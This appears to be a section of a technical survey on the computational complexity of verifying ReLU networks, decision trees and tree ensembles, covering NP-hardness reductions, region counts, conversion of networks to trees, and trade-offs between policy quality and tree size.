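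As in the shallow network, the input can take values that are not valid codes, and here almost every number between 0 and 1 is invalid. Another subnetwork with two neurons per layer outputs zero only very close to the 2ᵈ valid codes. It serves a similar purpose to |x − ½| in the shallow network. Three neurons per layer are enough to read the digits and evaluate the clauses, and a fourth carries the error for invalid codes to the output. Verification is therefore NP-complete for networks with four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. With one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time because the output has few linear pieces and never changes direction as the input grows. The complexity for two or three neurons per layer is an open question.

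Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, reach the same result for width 4 differently, using four inputs and a network that simulates a general-purpose computer step by step. Their conclusion that verification gets harder with depth and not with width is right for networks of a fixed width, but the reduction with one hidden layer shows that a shallow network can be just as hard if it is wide. Only a limit on both depth and width would guarantee polynomial time, because it limits the number of neurons and therefore the number of activation patterns, and the verifier can solve one linear program for each pattern.

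### Approximate answers

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* shows that even approximating the network's largest output in a region within any constant factor is NP-hard, so settling for a rough estimate doesn't avoid the problem in general. The reason is easiest to see with a different reduction from the same paper, which starts from graphs instead of formulas.

Positive Cut is the problem of deciding whether the vertices of a graph can be divided into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. Each edge's weight is a positive or negative whole number. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* proves that this problem is NP-complete and reduces it to deciding whether a ReLU network with one hidden layer has a positive output for some input.

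A suitable network has one input per vertex. For each edge, it uses two neurons to compute |xᵤ − xᵥ|, the absolute difference between the inputs at the edge's two ends, and multiplies this by the edge's weight. The output is the sum over all edges. Suppose a triangle has weights 2 for AB, −1 for AC and −1 for BC. The input (1, 0, 0) separates A from the other two vertices, and the output is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, the total weight of the edges between the two groups.

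This network does not need to test whether each input is exactly 0 or 1. As a threshold moves from 0 to 1, it separates the vertices whose inputs are above it from the rest, and the network's output is the average weight of these divisions. At (1, ½, 0), the threshold separates C from A and B for the first half of the way, with weight −2, and A from B and C for the second half, with weight 1. The average is −½, which matches the network's output. An average can be positive only if at least one division has positive weight, so inputs between 0 and 1 never create a false counterexample.

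If no division has positive weight, the largest output over inputs from 0 to 1 is 0, which the network reaches when all inputs are equal. Otherwise the maximum is positive. An algorithm that always came within a fixed factor of the maximum, however large the factor, would have to return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would solve Positive Cut.

The September 2026 version of *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* shows that, with one hidden layer, approximating the maximum is also W[1]-hard in the number of inputs.

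The argument depends on the difference between zero and a very small positive number, but the problem can be hard even when a fixed absolute error is allowed. Bournez and colleagues consider networks of width 4 with outputs between 0 and 1. They show that if such a network may run a limited number of times in a row, finding its worst output to within any fixed error below ¼ is NP-hard.

Some incomplete verifiers compute an upper bound on the network's output. The bound may be good on many networks, but these results show that unless P = NP, no such verifier can guarantee a bound within a fixed factor of the true maximum on every network.

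### Where the exponential number comes from

Bollig translates a network into a logical formula in which each neuron becomes an "or" between two linear cases. The formula is about as long as the network. Multiplying out the "or"s gives 2ᵐ separate linear programs for m hidden neurons. That is 1,024 programs for 10 neurons and about 10⁹⁰ for 300.

Many of these combinations never occur. The network for the two-clause formula has eight neurons and therefore 256 conceivable patterns. But the two neurons for each variable are never on at the same time, and both switch at the plane xᵢ = ½. The three variables therefore give three planes, and the two clause neurons add one each. These five planes divide the three-dimensional input space into only 24 regions.

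The number of regions is at most proportional to n^((ℓ−1)d), where n is the number of neurons per hidden layer, ℓ the number of layers and d the number of inputs. A verifier can list the regions layer by layer, cutting each one along the planes where the next layer's neurons switch on or off, and then solve a linear program for each final region. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* describes such an algorithm, which is practical only when d and ℓ are very small.

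In the networks built from formulas, d equals the number of variables. The planes xᵢ = ½ alone cut the query region into 2ᵈ parts, one for each assignment. A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses gives a network with only 300 hidden neurons and about 700 non-zero input weights, but at least 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) regions.

Depth can have the same effect with a single input. The two-neuron function 2 · max(0, x) − 4 · max(0, x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second. Feeding its output into another copy doubles the number of rises and falls. Ten copies, with 20 neurons in total, produce 1,024 linear pieces.

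In one variant of their reduction, Sälzer and Lange remove the ReLUs from the clauses and have the network output the sum of each clause's literals. The query requires every sum to be at least 1. These conditions are linear, and a linear program can handle thousands of them at once. The only ReLUs left are those that compute |xᵢ − ½|, yet the problem is still NP-hard. The difficulty comes from requiring each input to be exactly 0 or 1, which a linear program can't express, and 50 such inputs have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations.

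A tree also branches at each test, but it has a separate leaf for every combination of test results that it distinguishes. A tree with a leaf for each of the 2⁵⁰ assignments would be too large to store or to check, even in linear time. The network needs only a few hundred numbers because the neurons for different variables operate in parallel, so it can be described without listing their combinations.

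## How large must a tree be to do what a network does?

A verifier checks a decision tree in time proportional to its number of leaves, which can double with each level of depth. A tree of depth D, whose longest path has D tests, can therefore have 2ᴰ leaves. At ten million leaves per second, checking a full tree takes a tenth of a second at depth 20, 30 hours at depth 40 and more than 3,600 years at depth 60. Choosing an action for one state is still easy, because it takes at most 60 tests even in the deepest of these trees.

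Learned trees can be far from full. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) starts one experiment from a tree of depth 19 with 236 tests, whereas a full tree of that depth has 524,287. Depth alone therefore doesn't determine the verification time. The comparison with networks depends on how many leaves a tree needs to represent a function that a network computes with a given number of neurons.

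### Parity

The parity of 20 bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Every decision tree that computes this function has at least 2²⁰ (1,048,576) leaves. To see why, suppose the path to some leaf doesn't test one of the bits. Flipping that bit changes the parity, but the input still reaches the same leaf, so the leaf's output is wrong for one of the two inputs. Every path must therefore test all 20 bits, and each leaf receives exactly one input.

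Allowing a few errors barely reduces the number of leaves a tree needs. A leaf whose path skips a bit is wrong for half of the inputs that reach it, so a tree with 99% accuracy still needs a separate leaf for each of at least 98% of the inputs, which is more than a million leaves.

A ReLU network needs only 20 hidden neurons in one layer. They all receive the number of ones, s = x₁ + … + x₂₀, and switch on one after another as s grows:

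f(x) = max(0, s) − 2 · max(0, s − 1) + 2 · max(0, s − 2) − … − 2 · max(0, s − 19).

The output rises from 0 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at s = 2, and continues to zigzag. At s = 3, for example, it is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. *Comparison of the Representational Power of Random Forests, Binary Decision Diagrams* (Kumano and Akutsu, 2022) describes a similar network whose neurons compare s with different thresholds. The network grows in proportion to the number of bits, while the tree doubles in size with each bit.

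The parity network is also easier to verify than the tree. Its neurons switch on along parallel planes, which cut the inputs between 0 and 1 into 20 regions, so 20 linear programs are enough to answer a query.

The tree is so large because its branches never merge. Branches can merge in a binary decision diagram, so it needs only one test for the first bit and two for each later bit (one for an even count so far and one for an odd count), or 39 tests in total. No path tests a bit twice, so the linear-time robustness check from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* still works on the diagram.

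In the opposite direction, from tree to network, Kumano and Akutsu prove that a three-layer ReLU network can reproduce any tree on a finite set of inputs, with a number of neurons proportional to the size of the tree. The first layer evaluates the tests. The second has a neuron for each leaf that responds only if all the tests on the leaf's path succeed, and the output layer adds up the leaf neurons for each action. The set of inputs has to be finite because a tree's output jumps at a threshold, while a ReLU network's output is continuous and needs a small gap in which to change. So a network needs to be at most a constant factor larger than a tree for the same policy, while a tree may have to be exponentially larger than a network.

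### A slanted boundary

Few policies resemble parity, but many have slanted boundaries. Under the two-second rule, the car brakes if x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 0. A network can represent this rule with a single neuron, but a tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase.

For distances up to 100 metres and speeds up to 50 metres per second, the boundary runs from corner to corner. Rescaling both features to the range from 0 to 1 and reversing one of them turns it into the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 on the unit square. The staircase divides the square into k columns of width 1/k. In each column, the tree compares x₂ with the height of the line at the column's centre. The line runs above this threshold in one half of the column and below it in the other, which leaves two small triangles with the wrong action. Each has two sides of length 1/(2k) and so an area of 1/(8k²).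 The total error is

k · 2 · 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k).

Reaching an error of 1% takes 25 columns with two leaves each, or 50 leaves in total. For the car, each column covers 4 metres of distance and has a speed threshold that is off by at most 1 metre per second.

No other tree with single-feature tests does better. Suppose the line crosses a leaf's box and the piece inside has width p. The box contains both ends of this piece, so it also contains the square of side p that has the piece as its diagonal. The leaf has the same action for both halves of that square, so it errs on an area of at least p²/2. The widths of the pieces add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. A tree with L leaves therefore errs on at least L · (1/L)²/2 = 1/(2L) of the unit square, so it needs at least 50 leaves to reduce the error to 1%.

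A verifier can easily handle fifty leaves, but the number grows quickly with the number of features in the weighted sum. For x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1.5 in the unit cube, the columns stand on a grid of k × k cells. The error is again about 1/(4k), so an error of 1% takes 625 columns. With d features, the staircase has k^(d−1) columns. At k = 25, four features take 15,625 columns and ten take about 4 × 10¹², and the error rises slightly, to about 1.2%. The network still needs one neuron, with one weight per feature. Features that don't appear in the sum add no leaves to the tree, so a boundary that involves two features out of a hundred still takes 50 leaves.

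An oblique split would represent the boundary with one test. Trees that reproduce a network exactly are built from such splits.

### Reading a network as a tree

The first hidden neuron of a ReLU network is on or off depending on the sign of a weighted sum of the features, so testing its state is an oblique split. Once this state is known, the input to a neuron in the next layer may also become a weighted sum of the features, though a different one on each side of the split. A tree can therefore test one neuron per level.

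Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, illustrate this with two neurons. The first is on if x₁ − x₂ + 1 ≥ 0. If it is off, the test for the second is −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 ≥ 0. If it is on, the second also receives four times the first's output, so the test becomes −3x₂ + 8 ≥ 0. With M neurons, such a tree has 2ᴹ leaves and 2ᴹ − 1 tests, all derived from the M neurons' weights. Lee and Jaakkola used this compression to train oblique trees for predicting properties of molecules. Their networks look up the final output in a table indexed by the activation pattern, so the output is constant in each region, as in a tree.

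An ordinary ReLU network is linear in each region instead, so its tree has a linear function at each leaf. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network is exactly equivalent to such a tree, but notes that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) describes a tree whose depth equals the number of hidden neurons, so a first layer with 64 neurons already produces 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

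However, no input can reach many of the branches, so pruning them doesn't change the function. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden neurons to approximate y = x², which gives a tree with 16 leaves. On one path, the tree tests whether x < 0.32 after already establishing that x < −1.16. Removing such redundant tests reduces the tree to five leaves. The pruned tree stores 14 numbers, only one more than the network. For a second toy network, which separates two half-moon shapes, the tree stores 39 numbers and the network 15.

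The same construction works for policies. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) trains a ReLU network by reinforcement learning and then rewrites it as an oblique tree with one level per neuron. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), Monke, Fresz and colleagues extended exact conversion to convolutional and recurrent networks and designed an algorithm that saves time and memory. They still expect scaling problems with more complex networks and image tasks.

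### What conversion cannot do

Unless P = NP, no algorithm can convert every ReLU network into an exactly equivalent tree in polynomial time. Suppose first that all inputs are 0 or 1 and that the tree tests one feature at a time. A polynomial-time converter would then solve 3-SAT as follows:

1. Translate the formula into a network that adds up the clause penalties from the previous section. Since the inputs can't take values between 0 and 1, the neurons for |xᵢ − ½| aren't needed.
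2. Convert the network into a tree. The tree has polynomial size, because the converter has no time to write down a larger one.
3. Visit every leaf that some input can reach and look for the output 0. Because each test involves a single feature, checking the features one at a time shows whether a leaf is reachable. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when a reachable leaf has the output 0.

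All three steps take polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

For trees with single-feature tests, parity rules out such a converter even without assuming P ≠ NP, because the tree it would have to write is exponentially large. The argument from 3-SAT adds that conversion can be hard even when a tiny tree exists. If a formula has no satisfying assignment, its penalties never add up to 0, so a tree that only reports whether they do needs just one leaf. Suppose a converter for this yes/no version of the network ran in time polynomial in the sizes of the network and the smallest equivalent tree. We could run it for the maximum time it would need if the smallest tree were one leaf. If it finished, the leaves would show whether the formula has a satisfying assignment. If it didn't, the smallest tree must have more than one leaf, so the formula has a satisfying assignment. This converter would also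 prove that P = NP.

The algorithms described above produce oblique trees, which need a different argument. An oblique tree can compute the parity of 20 bits with about 20 leaves, because it can test the number of ones directly. Step 3 would also fail, since finding a 0/1 input that reaches a given leaf of an oblique tree is NP-hard in general. But the trees these algorithms produce match the network on all real inputs, so the algorithms can be applied to the full network from the previous section, including the neurons for |xᵢ − ½|. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when this network's output can reach d/2 for inputs between 0 and 1. Each leaf of the tree has a linear function and a region bounded by linear inequalities, so solving one linear program per leaf determines whether the output can reach d/2. A polynomial-time converter to oblique trees would therefore also imply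 that P = NP.

Conversion therefore moves the work of verification into building the tree, without removing it. The two-clause formula from the previous section, (X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃), corresponds to a tree with five leaves. If X₂ is true, the formula is true, and otherwise it is true exactly when X₁ and X₃ differ. The solutions are easy to read off this tree, but whoever built it had to find them first. Conversion can still save work overall, because the same tree can be used for any number of later queries.

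### Why small controllers escape the blow-up

In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) turn a network into a tree, verify the tree and keep the network for controlling the system. They call the tree a soft decision tree, but each input follows a single path, so it works like an oblique tree.

Their algorithm never creates the impossible branches. At each node, it keeps track of the region of states that reach the node and applies three rules:

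- If some neuron can be both on and off within the region, split on that neuron. Two linear programs decide this, one for each case.
- If every neuron's state is fixed but more than one action can still have the largest output, split on the difference between two of the outputs.
- Otherwise, make the node a leaf with the one remaining action.

The small network for the car, f(x) = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) − 3 · max(0, x₂ − 30), shows how this works. The root tests whether x₁ − 2x₂ > 0. If not, f is never positive, and the car brakes whether the second neuron is on or off, so the two leaves on this side can be merged into one. If so, the next test is whether x₂ > 30. At lower speeds f equals x₁ − 2x₂, which is positive, so the car accelerates. At higher speeds f equals x₁ − 5x₂ + 90, which can have either sign, so the tree must also test its sign. The merged tree has four leaves.

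The size of the tree depends on how many regions the neurons can create. A layer of n neurons gives n planes, and n planes cut a d-dimensional space into at most

R = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j planes out of n. Chang and colleagues apply this bound once per hidden layer and add a factor for the splits between actions. With ℓ − 1 hidden layers and a actions, the tree has at most R^(ℓ−1) · 2ᵃ nodes. For fixed d, ℓ and a, this is polynomial in the width n, but it is exponential in the number of inputs, layers and actions.

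One of their networks has two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three actions. In this case R = 1 + 32 + 496 = 529, and the bound is about 2.2 million nodes, compared with 2⁶⁴ conceivable activation patterns. With four inputs and two layers of eight neurons, R² is 26,569 and the number of patterns is 65,536, so the reduction is much smaller. There is no reduction when the network has at least as many inputs as neurons per layer, because R is then 2ⁿ. An image classifier with 784 inputs and 100 neurons in its first layer could have 2¹⁰⁰ regions after that layer alone. Small controllers avoid this exponential growth mainly because their states have few features.

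Chang and colleagues tested the method on two standard control tasks. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, and the state consists of its position and velocity. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole, and the state has four features. Every conversion from network to tree took less than 60 seconds. The researchers then checked what the controller does over many steps, replacing the set of reachable states with a surrounding box along the way. Checking the tree was up to 21 times faster than checking the network for MountainCar over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast for CartPole over 25 steps. The advantage grew with the number of layers in the network.

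The speed-up comes from a simpler formula. For the network, the solver needs an extra variable and an "or" for every neuron at every step, whereas the tree's tests refer directly to the state. The researchers ran both versions on their own solver and left a broader comparison with leading verification tools to future work, so the 21-fold gain may not carry over to verifiers designed for networks.

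A simple policy can also be hard to verify. When the researchers encoded all the steps in a single formula, verification exceeded the 60,000-second limit beyond 38 steps even for a MountainCar network with one hidden neuron, and beyond 64 steps for the three-leaf MountainCar tree. For CartPole, verification failed for all controllers beyond 10 steps.

### Policy quality against tree size

Exact conversion preserves every decision the network makes, including those that do not affect the result. A designer who only needs a good policy can look for a small tree directly. Recent work does this for Markov decision processes, which are models that list an environment's states, the actions and the probabilities of each next state. A policy's value can be, for example, its probability of reaching a goal or its expected number of steps.

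Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of a robot in a small maze that sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. Part of the maze is shaped like a staircase, which is hard to describe with single-feature tests. A tree of depth 2 steers the robot around this part and acts suboptimally if the robot slips into it, but the robot still reaches the exit in 13.3 steps on average.

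Their program, dtPaynt, searches for the best tree up to a given depth. They compare it with dtControl, which turns one fixed policy into a tree. The difference matters because a task can have many optimal policies, some far easier to write as trees than others. In one case, dtPaynt found an optimal tree of depth 2, even though the optimal policy computed by a standard tool didn't fit into a tree of depth 5.

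The table shows some of the trade-offs. A quality of 0% means choosing actions at random, and 100% means following the best possible policy, which dtControl's trees reproduce.

| Task | Tests in dtControl's tree | Tests in the smaller tree | Quality of the smaller tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol | about 380 | 10 | 93% |
| Consensus protocol, larger version | 841 | 452 | 99% |
| Stations sharing a network cable, larger version | 236 | 22 | 99% |
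| Pac-Man | 144 | 6 | 76% |

For the two larger versions, dtPaynt could not find a good small tree from scratch, so the researchers used it to replace parts of dtControl's tree. On three other tasks, good trees need more than eight levels, and dtPaynt did not get close to the best value within its 20-minute limit. In one of them, a maze, a tree 25 times smaller than dtControl's reached a quality of 76%. Small trees are quick to verify, but finding good ones is also hard in theory, because deciding whether some tree of a given shape reaches a given value is NP-hard.

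*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set ε, the largest acceptable loss in value. The tool first discards states in which the choice of action has little or no effect. It then learns a tree from the remaining states, prunes it and computes its exact value to check that the loss is within ε. For a robot on a slippery hillside, the older dtControl 2 produces a tree with 33 nodes. The new tool produces one with 21 nodes without any loss, or five if the probability of success may drop by 0.001.

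The tool found trees with at most 15 nodes, and therefore at most eight leaves, for 15 of the 38 benchmarks at ε = 0, 28 at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 30 at ε = 10⁻². Numerical instability prevented the tool from handling some benchmarks at ε = 0, which may explain part of the jump from 15 to 28. Some trees also have tests that compare weighted sums or use conditions taken from the model's description, so they are more complex than their node counts suggest.

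With ε = 10⁻², 18 of the 38 trees were a single node. One benchmark models processes that compete for a shared resource, and dtControl 2 represents its policy with 171,373 nodes. Kinská and colleagues found that every choice in this model is optimal, so one node is enough. Results like this show that a tree's size can greatly overstate a task's difficulty, but they also mean that many of these benchmarks are weak tests of what small trees can do.

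A guarantee about a policy's value also isn't enough to answer a verification query. It applies to runs from the start state, while a query may cover states that the tool discarded because the policy rarely or never reaches them. The tree's action in those states is arbitrary. If that action isn't available, the policy picks an available one at random, so a verifier must treat every available action as a possible output.

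## Why does adding trees together make checking NP-complete?

Practitioners usually train tens or hundreds of small trees and add up the outputs, which tends to predict better than a single tree. The sum can also represent a complicated function compactly. Fifty stumps (trees with one split) that test 50 different features have 100 leaves in total, but they divide the input space into 2⁵⁰ boxes, and their sum can take a different value in each one. If it does, a single tree for the same function would need 2⁵⁰ leaves, about 10¹⁵.

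Unlike a single tree, an ensemble doesn't list its boxes, which makes it much like a ReLU network. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that deciding whether some input makes an ensemble's output positive is NP-complete.

### One tree per clause

Membership in NP is easier to show for tree ensembles than for ReLU networks. An ensemble's output depends only on which side of each threshold the features lie, so if a counterexample exists, there is always one with short numbers. Running the ensemble once is enough to check it.

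The hardness proof again starts from 3-SAT. A feature value above 0.5 counts as true and any other value as false. Each clause becomes a tree of depth 3 that tests the clause's variables one after another. As soon as a literal is true, the path ends in a leaf with value +1. The only path on which all three literals are false ends in a leaf with value −c, where c is the number of clauses.

If an assignment makes every clause true, the trees add up to c. If it makes any clause false, that clause's tree contributes −c and the others together contribute at most c − 1, so the sum is at most −1. The output can therefore be positive exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

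Take the two-clause formula from the section on networks and add a third clause:

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₁ or not X₂ or X₃).

The third tree first tests whether x₁ > 0.5. If not, it outputs +1. Otherwise it tests x₂, and outputs +1 if x₂ is at most 0.5. If x₂ is above 0.5, it tests x₃, and outputs +1 if x₃ is above 0.5 and −3 if x₃ is below.

| Input | First tree | Second tree | Third tree | Sum |
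|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| (½, ½, ½) | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The assignment (1, 1, 0) satisfies the first two clauses but fails the third. In the last row, the trees treat ½ as false, so the input gives the same result as (0, 0, 0). The trees round every input to an assignment, so this reduction doesn't need the extra neurons that handled values like ½ in the network.

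A random forest whose trees each cast one equal vote can't use the value −c, but adding c − 1 trees that always vote no has the same effect. Yes wins by c votes to c − 1 if every clause is true, but if even one is false, yes gets at most c − 1 votes and no wins.

Kantchelian and colleagues also wrote the query as a mixed-integer program, which later verifiers adapted. It has a 0/1 variable for each distinct test and a variable between 0 and 1 for each leaf. In each tree the leaf variables add up to 1, and a leaf's variable can be positive only if every test on its path has the result that leads to that leaf. Tests on the same feature must also be consistent, so if x₁ ≤ 20 holds, x₁ ≤ 70 must hold too. Unlike the encoding for networks, this encoding needs no bounding constant.

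Solving the program can take exponential time, but it was fast enough to find the nearest counterexamples for trained classifiers of handwritten digits. Boosted trees and random forests were the most brittle of the models compared, which included a neural network.

### Combined outputs as cliques

Chen and colleagues turn the query into a search in a graph. The vertices are the leaves of all the trees, except those whose boxes miss the query region. An edge joins two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. A state in the query region reaches one leaf in each of the K trees and lies in all K boxes, so edges join all of these leaves to each other, forming a clique. Answering the query then means determining whether the graph has a clique with one leaf from each tree whose values add up to more than zero.

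This is correct only if every such clique belongs to some state, meaning that boxes that overlap in pairs must share a common point. To prove that they do, consider one feature and let (lᵢ, rᵢ] be the interval of box i. Let l be the largest lower end and r the smallest upper end. Some box i has lower end l, and some box j has upper end r. These two boxes overlap or are the same box, so l < r. Every value in (l, r] therefore lies in all K intervals. Picking one such value for each feature gives a point in all K boxes.

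The argument still works if the query box is one of the boxes. It fails for regions with slanted sides. For example, three thin strips along the sides of a triangle overlap in pairs at the corners, but no point lies in all three.

The car's two stumps test whether x₁ > 20 and whether x₂ ≤ 30, and each outputs +1 or −1. Suppose a third stump outputs +2 if x₁ > 70 and 0 otherwise, so that the car also accelerates at high speed when the road ahead is clear. The three stumps have eight combinations of leaves, but two are impossible because the leaves x₁ ≤ 20 and x₁ > 70 don't overlap, so the graph has six cliques.

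How many cliques can there be? Choosing one of L leaves from each of K trees gives at most Lᴷ. A different count starts from the thresholds. The ensemble has K(L − 1) tests, so its thresholds cut each feature's axis into at most KL intervals and the whole input space into at most (KL)ᵈ cells. All states in a cell reach the same leaf of every tree, so there can't be more cliques than cells. Chen and colleagues use a general theorem about graphs of overlapping boxes, which gives the slightly larger number (2KL)ᵈ, and state the running time as

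min{O(Lᴷ), O((2KL)ᵈ)}.

For K = 100 trees with L = 32 leaves each, the bound Lᴷ is about 10¹⁵⁰. The bound (2KL)ᵈ is about 41 million with d = 2 features, but about 10⁷⁶ with 20. It is polynomial when the number of features is fixed. In the ensembles built from 3-SAT formulas, the number of trees and the number of features both grow with the formula, so neither bound is polynomial in the formula's size.

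Chen and colleagues' algorithm builds the cliques tree by tree. It finds all overlapping pairs of leaves in the first two trees, replaces each pair with the box they share, and compares these boxes with the leaves of the third tree. This saves a lot of work when few leaves overlap, but the list of boxes can still grow exponentially. For large ensembles, the algorithm therefore merges only small groups of trees and adds up the largest value from each group. If the total is negative, no counterexample exists. If it is positive, a counterexample may or may not exist, because the best boxes of different groups may not overlap. The solver Veritas also searches for cliques.

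The fastest version of the bound doesn't merge any trees. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses it to train ensembles whose robustness is easy to prove. It takes time proportional to the number of leaves, but it fails on the ensembles built from formulas because every tree has a leaf with the value +1, so the bound is c whether or not the formula has a satisfying assignment.

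### How deep do the trees have to be?

The reduction from 3-SAT uses trees of depth 3. For stumps, which are trees of depth 1, Andriushchenko and Hein show that an exact check over a box is fast. Each stump tests one feature, so the verifier can group the stumps by feature and write the ensemble as a sum of single-feature functions. In a box, each feature's value can be chosen independently, so the largest possible output is the sum of the largest values of these functions.

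For the car's three stumps, distance contributes −1 up to 20 metres, +1 from there to 70 metres, and +3 beyond. Speed contributes +1 up to 30 metres per second and −1 above. If the query box runs from 10 to 25 metres and from 20 to 35 metres per second, the highest contribution of each feature is +1. The sum is 2, so the car can accelerate somewhere in the box, for instance at 22 metres and 25 metres per second.

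With K stumps, the whole check takes O(K log K) time, most of it for sorting the thresholds. A model can have exponentially many regions and still be easy to check. For example, 1,000 stumps that put ten thresholds on each of 100 features divide the input space into 11¹⁰⁰ cells, but the verifier only has to check 1,100 intervals.

If the limit applies instead to the sum of the changes or to the Euclidean distance, the allowed changes don't form a box, and a larger change to one feature leaves less for the others. Wang and colleagues prove that checking a sum of stumps is then NP-complete. They reduce from the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some selection of items has total weight at most C and total value at least D.

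Suppose three items weigh 3, 4 and 5 and are worth 4, 5 and 6, with C = 7 and D = 9. Each item becomes a feature that starts at 0 and has a single stump. Raising the feature above the item's weight lowers the output by the item's value. The output starts at 8.5, and the changes may total at most 7.5. (The published proof lacks the added and subtracted halves, which settle ties when all weights and values are whole numbers.) Raising the first two features just above 3 and 4 lowers the output to −0.5, so the first two items solve the knapsack problem. The other two pairs are too heavy. If the region were a box instead, each feature could change by up to 7.5, and the verifier could cross all three thresholds.

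For the Euclidean distance, the thresholds are the square roots of the weights. The same idea works for every distance that adds up powers of the changes. But if the limit is on the number of features that change, every change counts equally. Checking is then fast again, because the verifier can rank the features by how far each can lower the output and pick those that lower it most.

Knapsack is one of the easier NP-complete problems, because a table of partial solutions solves it quickly unless the numbers are very large. Wang and colleagues use this method in a verifier. They divide the allowed change to the input into small steps and compute, feature by feature, the lowest output reachable with each number of steps. Rounding to whole steps always allows slightly too much change, so the verifier may raise a false alarm but never misses a counterexample.

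With trees of depth 2, even the box query becomes hard. Such a tree can make the best value of one feature depend on another, so the sum no longer splits into a separate function for each feature. Giving each clause two literals instead of three and keeping the values +1 and −c would not prove hardness, because a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether all clauses of such a formula can be true together.

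The reduction has to count the true clauses instead. MAX-2-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes at least k two-literal clauses true, and it is NP-complete. Each clause becomes a tree of depth 2 with the value 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. A constant of −(k − ½), added to the leaves of one tree, makes the sum positive exactly when at least k clauses are true. Take the four clauses

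(A or B), (A or not B), (not A or B), (not A or not B).

Every assignment makes exactly three of them true. The sum is therefore always ½ for k = 3 and −½ for k = 4, so the answer is yes in the first case and no in the second. Each tree has only three leaves.

*Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (Mišić, 2017) gives a different proof for trees of depth 2. Mišić wanted to find the inputs that maximise an ensemble's prediction, such as the prices with the highest predicted profit. Finding the largest output also answers a verification query. The proof uses the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. The ensemble's input represents a set of vertices. For each vertex, a stump subtracts 1 if the set includes it. For each edge, a tree of depth 2 subtracts one more than the total number of vertices if the set includes neither end. Missing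 an edge therefore lowers the output more than including every vertex would, so the largest output is minus the size of the smallest cover. In a triangle, two vertices touch all three edges and give an output of −2, while a single vertex leaves one edge uncovered and gives −1 − 4 = −5.

Wang and colleagues credit Kantchelian and colleagues with proving NP-hardness for trees of depth 2 or more, but Kantchelian and colleagues' reduction needs trees of depth 3. The complexity for each kind of region is as follows.

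| Model | Box | Limit on the sum of changes or the Euclidean distance | Limit on the number of changed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree of any depth | linear time | linear time | linear time |
| Sum of stumps | polynomial time | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Sum of trees of depth 2 or more | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

### Many small trees or a few large ones

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the difficulty comes from the number of trees or from their size. It considers 0/1 features and the same kinds of question that Barceló, Monet and colleagues asked about single models. On each of these questions, tree ensembles fall into the same complexity class as ReLU networks, so adding trees together removes the whole theoretical advantage that single trees had. Adding networks together doesn't move them into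 a harder class, because a sum of networks is itself a network of about the same total size.

Bassan and colleagues prove that all of these questions stay just as hard when every tree has constant size. They become easier when the number of trees is fixed, because a verifier can then go through all Lᴷ combinations of leaves in polynomial time, whereas ensembles of linear models are already hard with two members. The exception is finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the output, which is NP-hard even for one tree.

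However, the number of trees probably has to stay in the exponent. Checking whether given features guarantee the output is coW[1]-complete in K, the counterpart of W[1]-completeness for questions where the answer is no if a counterexample exists. The proof that checking belongs to this class translates the search for a counterexample into the standard W[1]-complete problem, finding a clique with K vertices in a graph. If the number of leaves per tree is also bounded, Lᴷ depends only on K, and the rest of the work is polynomial even with very many features.

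Suppose a designer can use 1,024 leaves in total. Two trees with 512 leaves each give 262,144 combinations of one leaf from each tree, while 256 trees with four leaves each give about 10¹⁵⁴. Both figures are upper limits, because the leaves in many combinations may not overlap. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are preferable to many shallow ones when explanations have to be computable. However, the two designs can't represent the same functions. Merging shallow trees into deeper ones without changing their sum can multiply the numbers of leaves, so the designer may have to accept a different and possibly worse policy.

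### Comparing two or three inputs

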